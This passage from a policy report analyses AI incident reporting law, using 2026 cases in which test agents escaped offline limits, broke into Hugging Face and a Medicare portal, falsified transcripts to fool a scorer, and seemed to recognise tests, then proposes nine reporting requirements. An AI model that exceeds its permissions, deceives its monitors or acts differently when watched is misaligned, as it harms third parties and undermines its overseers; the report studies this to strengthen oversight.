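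A catalogue can also show when behaviour changes. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively erased evidence from its own records. METR found that agents in the July attack had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A single company looking only at its own cases would have had more trouble seeing that this was new.

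### Why California's law did not apply

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The agents had clearly escaped their developer's control, but this did not trigger the reporting requirement because nobody was hurt.

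The deception clause is the one that might have required OpenAI to file a report. The agents falsified records to mislead an automated scorer, which is arguably part of the developer's monitoring. The law exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so the exemption might not apply. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions nobody directed, which makes it harder to argue that the incident failed this condition. The state's reading is still reasonable, because METR found only small falsifications, which the agents made to cheat on a test.

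The other cases were further from the threshold. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, and Australia had no AI safety law. Its government plans to introduce one in 2027, and in September it said it would investigate whether the breach had broken existing laws.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. If the Code covers break-ins like these, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was due by about 25 July and its report on Medicare by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Australia. But these reports go to European authorities, not to the public or to a victim on another continent. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case fits none of the Code's categories cleanly.

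The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would drop the injury requirement, might have produced a warning in time. If OpenAI had treated the late-May internet access as a loss of control, it would have had to report it within 72 hours, about six weeks before the attack. That is a large assumption, since OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of similar activity in July. But a legal duty might have given the team that saw the activity a reason to tell someone senior.

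SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would rate each new model's risk in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since released models without publishing these ratings. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and it had published assessments under a different framework, though these did not cover loss of control. Ratings of released models would not have described the research model behind most of the July attack. The summaries of internal risk that developers must send to Cal OES might have described it, but they are confidential.

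### Calls to change the law, and a lawsuit

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for choosing a narrower law. After the break-in, he said Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, had been a mistake. The legislature is also responsible, because it changed some of SB 53's triggers to require actual harm. Without that change, the law might well have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents.

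OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

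This would be a real improvement and would probably have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. It would not have covered the wiki, which held nothing confidential, or most of the warnings of May and June, when the agents were mainly misusing OpenAI's own systems. The word "could" might bring in some near misses, but a company can easily read it more narrowly, as Honda did with "notice". SB 53's incident definition already applies to unreleased models, so extending the law to training would not help unless the legislature also relaxed the injury requirement.

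OpenAI's proposal was still a request in late August. OpenAI published it on 21 August, ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, so an amendment will probably have to wait until 2027.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Fifteen states had already demanded that the company preserve evidence. The lawsuit came four months after the attack, too late to give early warning, but a court can order OpenAI to produce its records, which Cal OES has no express power to do. The suit may also make other developers more cautious about what they publish, since OpenAI's own reports contain much of the public evidence about the attack. METR wrote that it had a similar concern in mind when drafting its report, because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting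 outside investigators.

### What the published cases leave out

The published cases are only the ones that somebody noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their cases by searching old records after the July attack, so the number of cases depends heavily on how hard each company looked. OpenAI's 19 cases therefore do not show that its models are more dangerous than those of a developer that has published none.

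OpenAI also decides what to publish and how much detail to give. Its October cases included an agent that bypassed a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was one of the Australian systems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some safety researchers doubted whether a voluntary framework would be enough.

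Almost none of the figures can be turned into rates. Anthropic's search is an exception, with three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But these tests lacked the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models, which the company says would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If both are right, the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but neither company has published it.

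Incidents may also become harder to notice. Many of the 2026 cases came to light because staff or other software could read the reasoning that models wrote out in plain language. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs in its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that the model knew when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave well in them and differently elsewhere. If developers report fewer incidents in 2027, the models may be safer, or developers may be missing more of the models' misbehaviour.

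## What an AI incident reporting system needs

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, and California's law did not require the company to tell anyone. Nine changes would make it more likely that such an observation leads to a warning. Each responds to a past failure involving car defects or AI incidents, and several raise objections that lawmakers would have to answer.

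### Near misses, including those inside the company

Three of California's four triggers apply only after harm occurs, but the clearest early signs in the Cobalt and Hugging Face cases came from events that hurt nobody. Such events are usually far more common than injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which studies reporting in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded more than 99 per cent of those reports.

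A better trigger would depend on what the model did, whatever damage followed. Developers would report four kinds of event, whether or not they had released the model:

- A model enters a system, account or network that it has no permission to use.
- Someone takes a model's weights without permission, or the model copies them out itself.
- A model disables, evades or falsifies its developer's controls or records.
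- A model acts on real people or organisations when its task was a simulation.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows why the last kind belongs on the list. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's models had also broken into real companies while they were supposed to be in a simulation.

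Few governments require reports of AI near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report them in any of the twenty. Rules in some other fields already cover near misses. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigating them without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules treat them as data for managing risk.

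The main objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because broad criteria in other fields had brought in so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. Starting narrow is sound advice, but a list can be limited to certain kinds of event without requiring that they cause harm. Anthropic's search found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. At that rate, a developer with a million similar runs a year would report about 21. OpenAI published 19 cases of all kinds in about nine months. Even if both companies had missed nine-tenths of their cases, reporting all of them would mean at most a few hundred reports a year from each company, roughly what one NHTSA employee screened in a day.

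Attempts that a developer's controls block are probably much more common. Developers could report these as quarterly totals, with a full report whenever a model tries a new method.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that developers could be exempt from some reporting if they test their models enough before release and publish a summary. The 2026 incidents are a strong argument against this, because many of them happened during tests.

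### Definitions with worked examples

Honda's reading of the word "notice" accounted for three-quarters of the claims missing from its reports. Data breach laws had a similar problem. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

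A regulator can prevent much of this by publishing examples with the answers:

| Event | Report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in an offline test gets online and only reads a web page | Yes | It went beyond its permissions, whatever it did next |
| An agent tries to get online and the controls stop it | In the quarterly total | The controls worked, but a rising total is worth knowing about |
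| Testers tell a model to try to escape, and it gets out onto the internet | Yes | The testers wanted the attempt, but the environment did not hold |
| A model edits its own log to fool an automatic scorer | Yes, marked "doubtful" if staff are unsure | The developer may also use the log to monitor the model |
| A chatbot gives a user the wrong date for a tax return | No | It made an ordinary mistake within its permissions |

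A company that could not decide within a few days whether to report an event would have to report it and mark it as doubtful. Honda adopted a similar default after its penalty. The regulator would reply and publish an anonymous version of its answer as a new example. NHTSA, by contrast, declined to tell carmakers which codes to use.

The reporting period should start when an employee or a monitoring tool first records the event, so that a slow decision cannot delay the report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The first notice can be short, and Wei and Heim favour letting companies add details later.

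### Automatic reports that outsiders check

AI developers see most of the evidence, and Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. Clear definitions would limit that choice, but companies also need to check their records for missing data, since Honda left claims out of its reports because nobody checked a blank date field.

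A developer's monitoring software could give every serious alert a number. Staff would have to close each alert in one of three ways: reported, not reportable (with a reason), or false alarm. At the end of each quarter, the three totals would have to add up to the number of alerts. The company would also compare its reports with other lists, such as security tickets, users' complaints and messages from victims. NHTSA caught Honda and Fiat Chrysler through comparisons like these.

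An outside auditor would then test the result. If the auditor rereads 300 randomly chosen alerts that staff had dismissed, and finds that none should have been reported, the share of wrongly dismissed alerts is probably below 1 per cent. Random sampling works badly for events that set off no alert. If one run in 47,000 contains a break-in, a sample of 1,000 runs has only a 2 per cent chance of including one. For these events, the auditor could plant harmless imitations of an incident and count how many the company reports. This would give an estimate of the reporting rate, which nobody has for the car industry. If the company reported 40 of 50, its true rate would probably be between 67 and 89 per cent.

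The agents in the July attack falsified parts of some transcripts, so developers must keep transcripts where a model cannot change them. Sidhu and colleagues propose logs that reveal any tampering. They would also require software that filters out repeated alerts to let severe and new kinds of alerts through.

Keeping fuller records exposes a company to legal risk. Wei and Heim warn that firms expecting lawsuits may deliberately record less, and California's suit against OpenAI gives developers reason to expect lawsuits. In a survey Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. India's guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty.

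A law could require developers to keep the logs for a fixed time, so that keeping fewer records would be a violation. It could also stop courts from treating a prompt and complete report as an admission of fault, while leaving the logs available as evidence. Full immunity would go too far, because it might have protected Takata from the consequences of its false test reports.

### Fixed fields, with the cause kept apart

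GM's ignition fault ended up under several codes, partly because the people filing reports had to choose which part had failed before anyone knew. An AI report should begin with facts that staff can look up. Filled in for the Hugging Face attack, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, with its internal version number |
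| Setting | A cybersecurity test, with about 1,200 agents on the message board |
| Permissions and tools | A shared software store, with no internet access allowed |
| What staff saw | Agents online from 8 July, using strangers' credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems |
| Logs | The location of the saved records, and the date until which the company will keep them |
| Suspected cause (separate and open to revision) | At first unknown, later an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked |

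Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template similarly tells reporters to describe what the system did and to "avoid causal explanations", and asks about suspected causes in a separate part of the form. Reporters also mark dates and some other facts as known, estimated or unknown. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds the details that matter most for agents, including the exact version of the model and system, and what each tool allowed the agent to do. Two reports with the same version number and tool are easy to match, even if the reporters describe the events differently.

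A report can hold only a small part of the evidence. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Ezell and colleagues propose including edited logs in the report and having developers keep the full logs, including the model's written reasoning, for investigators. They noted that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. OpenAI took up to 55 days to document the Medicare breach. It still had the records because the agent was running inside OpenAI, but after a similar breach by a customer's agent, the evidence might be gone. Keeping records longer for agents with access to networks or bank accounts would reduce this risk, but users would lose some privacy.

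Companies may object that the fields reveal trade secrets, but most of the fields describe an event, not how the company built the model. The logs are more sensitive, and they can stay with the developer until an analyst asks for them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that companies can share more sensitive facts with the government alone if the government keeps them secure.

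### Usage figures

NHTSA's crash data cannot show whose driving software is safer because companies do not have to report mileage. Suppose one AI developer reports 12 break-ins from 6 million agent tasks, and another reports 3 from 300,000. The second developer reported fewer break-ins, but its rate is five times as high, at 10 per million tasks compared with 2. The comparison is still uncertain because, with only three cases, the second developer's true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 29 per million.

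Developers would therefore report each quarter how many tasks each model version carried out, divided by setting (tests, internal use, customer use) and by permissions, such as internet access. They should also report what share of those tasks they monitored, so that a company does not seem more dangerous just because it looks harder for incidents.

Developers publish little about how people use their models. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which developers scored 15 per cent on average for this information, the lowest score of any area. They suggest collecting usage figures from the websites and cloud services that distribute models, which would also cover freely downloadable models.

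Usage figures would also help answer the objection about small firms. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the concern that monitoring duties would burden small developers and give large ones a protective "moat". Filing a report is cheap, and a firm with no incidents files nothing. Continuous monitoring and outside audits cost much more. A law could require every frontier developer to report, but require audits only above a certain number of agent tasks. The number of tasks is a better guide to the danger than revenue, because a firm with few sales can still run many agents.

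### Pooling across developers and products

Six Takata inflators ruptured in cars of five makes before anyone linked the failures. AI developers were similarly isolated in 2026, and Anthropic searched for break-ins only after OpenAI announced its own.

A regulator that received a report of a new kind of behaviour could send every developer a short alert. The alert would describe the behaviour without naming the company, and ask each developer to search its records and reply within two weeks. That deadline would be reasonable because Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Some financial regulators already require a firm to group its own incidents and look for common causes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

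Companies that build products on someone else's model would have to name that model in their reports, because developers cannot be relied on to track their models in other firms' products. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published policies of eleven developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to do so.

The system would still miss some misuse. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. No developer would have logs of such an attack, so reports would have to come from victims, security firms and the sites that host the models.

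Security is the most serious objection to pooling. Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing general descriptions of risks and giving the details of a weakness first to those who can fix it. A central collection of such details would also attract thieves, which is another reason to leave full logs with developers until an analyst needs them.

Several governments now collect incident reports, but they do not receive the same ones. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, did not require a report. Hoefer writes that in October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked an official to design a process for reporting them to the federal government. No federal statute yet backs the demand for disclosure.

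Adding reporting systems without connecting them would repeat a mistake from cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies. California's law partly addresses this problem by letting the state accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict (text at CounselStack).

### A second channel for users, staff and researchers

Outsiders such as State Farm's researcher, the Wisconsin trooper and the German wiki's administrator noticed dangers before the responsible company acted on them.

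A government web form alone would reach few people. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. AI products should therefore include a simple way to report dangerous behaviour, and the companies that make them should pass serious cases on to the regulator. Only six of the eleven developers in Sidhu and colleagues' comparison clearly described a reporting channel. Complaints sent directly to the regulator would also let it check whether the developer had reported the same events.

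Staff need a reporting channel that their employer does not control. Aviation's confidential scheme, which NASA runs, suits individual employees. Relying on companies to join such a scheme voluntarily would be risky. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part in a similar scheme that NASA runs for railways, according to Wei and Heim. AI developers also compete intensely and have almost no trade unions, which were partners in some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

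### Analysts who can demand records

To avoid repeating NHTSA's mistake over Takata, an AI regulator would need security investigators, a statistician and engineers who have trained models. A small team could handle a few hundred reports a year. The regulator would also need the power to demand logs and interview staff as soon as it received a report. If analysts first had to show that a danger existed, they would face the same obstacle as NHTSA's screeners.

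Analysts should also be able to reproduce an event. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version under the same conditions, either on the company's premises or through a special connection. Developers replace models quickly, so the law would have to require them to keep a copy of any version involved in a serious incident.

METR could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI allowed it to, and GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) proposes a permanent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, like the boards that investigate transport accidents. Such an agency could find causes without deciding who should pay, which might make companies more willing to cooperate.

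An AI incident reporting system would cost public money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cybersecurity reports from American infrastructure operators will cost billions of dollars over ten years. An AI regulator should cost far less, because only a small number of companies train frontier models, while the cybersecurity system covers a large part of the economy.

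### A deadline and written reasons

NHTSA declined to investigate the Cobalt in 2007 and did not record why. A deadline alone would not fix this, because the agency regularly missed its own targets. It would help if a missed deadline had an automatic consequence. For example, if analysts had not decided within ten working days whether to investigate, the regulator would have to open an investigation, which could begin with a simple request for logs.

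Staff who decided not to investigate would record the explanation they accepted, the evidence for it, what new evidence would reopen the case, and who was responsible for watching for that evidence. In severe cases, a second analyst would review the decision. Publishing anonymized versions of these decisions would let outsiders judge the regulator's work. Qiao and colleagues include public records of how a government has handled particular AI incidents among their criteria for rating countries.

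### How published proposals compare

CSET's 2024 proposal combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, all under common minimum requirements. Its 2025 follow-up calls for mandatory reports to include the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. Wei and Heim's framework has seven parts: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The framework mainly helps lawmakers understand the choices, while Ezell and colleagues and Sidhu and colleagues give more detail on evidence and forms.

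| Requirement | Agreement in the proposals | Difference or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and internal events | CSET would make reports of near misses mandatory, and Wei and Heim see them as valuable | Wei and Heim note that such systems are usually voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines start after release, so they would not cover the Hugging Face attack |
| Worked examples and doubtful cases | Wei and Heim want clear thresholds | They say it is unclear which approach suits AI |
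| Automatic reports with outside checks | CSET suggests exploring automatic collection, and Sidhu and colleagues want tamper-evident logs | How to measure the share of incidents that a company leaves out |
| Fixed fields | CSET, Ezell and colleagues, and Sidhu and colleagues all propose them | How much a first report should say about causes |
| Usage figures | Bommasani and colleagues want data on how people use models | None of Wei and Heim's seven parts covers exposure |
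| Pooling | CSET and Wei and Heim want shared standards | Who would run the system across countries |
| Second channel | CSET and Wei and Heim support reports from the public | How to help people with little technical knowledge, which Sidhu and colleagues say few have studied |
| Skilled analysts with powers | CSET wants an investigation agency, and Ezell and colleagues want access to the model | Who could compel a company to cooperate |
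| Deadline and written reasons | Wei and Heim list what can follow a report, such as an audit | The time limits mostly apply to companies, not regulators |

The proposals are strongest on what a report should contain and weakest on whether it reaches the regulator and what the regulator does with it. NHTSA's record suggests that the last two deserve more attention, because the agency already had the trooper's report when it declined to investigate the Cobalt.

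Wei and Heim also point to a conflict that the nine requirements do not resolve. A system meant for learning works best when people can report without fear, but a system meant to hold companies responsible needs penalties, and few systems manage both. The most practical compromise is to have companies report to a regulator that can fine them for failing to report, while individual staff report to a separate body that cannot punish anyone.

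### Testing the list on three cases

The table gives a judgement of whether each requirement would have changed what happened.

| Requirement | GM ignition switch | Takata airbags | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses and internal events | Little, because NHTSA already had reports of stalls | Perhaps, because inflators ruptured in tests in 2000 | Yes, because staff saw agents online in late May |
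| Worked examples and doubtful cases | Little | Little | Yes, because staff did not see what the activity meant |
| Automatic reports with outside checks | Unknown, because nobody checked whether GM's reports were complete | Perhaps, by exposing false test data | Probably, after the alarm of 26 June |
| Fixed fields | Probably, by recording the key's position | Yes, by recording the supplier and the car's history | A little, by linking May with July |
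| Usage figures | No | No | No |
| Pooling | Perhaps, after similar recalls in 2011 | Yes, because several carmakers had cases | Little for Hugging Face, more for other victims |
| Second channel | No, because outsiders' reports had arrived | Perhaps, through engineers who objected | Perhaps, through the wiki's administrator |
| Skilled analysts with powers | Yes | Perhaps, because outside experts were also wrong | Yes, if a report had arrived |
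| Deadline and written reasons | Probably | Little, because NHTSA gave a reason in 2010 | Yes, if a report had arrived |

Usage figures would not have changed any of the three outcomes. They matter more for common, milder faults, where the question is whether a count is unusually high.

In the Cobalt case, better analysis would have helped more than additional reports. If every crash record had included the ignition key's position, analysts could have sorted the air bag failures by it and found several with the key in "accessory". If the panel had been required to give written reasons in November 2007, it would have had to state its theory about seat belts and off-road crashes, and a specialist could have challenged it. An investigation would have taken time, so it could have prevented at most some of the 12 crashes on GM's list that happened after the panel met.

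If SB 53's reporting triggers had applied to cars, they would have given NHTSA less information than it already had. GM would not have had to report a stall that hurt nobody. It might have had to report a fatal crash as a loss of control, but only if it had accepted that the car was to blame. Even then, it could have sent a short statement without the trooper's report.

Takata's airbag inflators are the hardest case for any reporting system because they ruptured so rarely. Pooled reports that named the supplier and showed where each car had been would have had the best chance of revealing the defect. Analysts with the power to order tests of old inflators might have found it sooner, but drivers would still have had to wait for repairs.

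Under SB 53's wording, the Alabama injury in 2004 might have produced a report within 15 days. But the state's yearly anonymous summary would not have shown other carmakers that they were buying from the same supplier. The law's deception trigger would not have covered staff giving a customer false test data, because it applies only to a model that deceives its developer.

Reporting could have helped most in the case of the Hugging Face attack, for which SB 53 produced no report. Under the nine requirements, with a 72-hour limit for a first notice, a report on the internet access of 26 May would have been due on 29 May. If analysts then had ten working days to decide, their deadline would have been 12 June, six days before an agent broke into the Medicare portal and about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

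This assumes the team that saw the agents online would have filed the report and that OpenAI would have acted on the regulator's questions. OpenAI might not have, since its staff let the test continue after the June alarm. None of the nine requirements would let a regulator order a company to stop a test. NHTSA can require a recall when a carmaker refuses one, and an AI regulator would need a similar power to pause a dangerous test until the developer fixed the problem.
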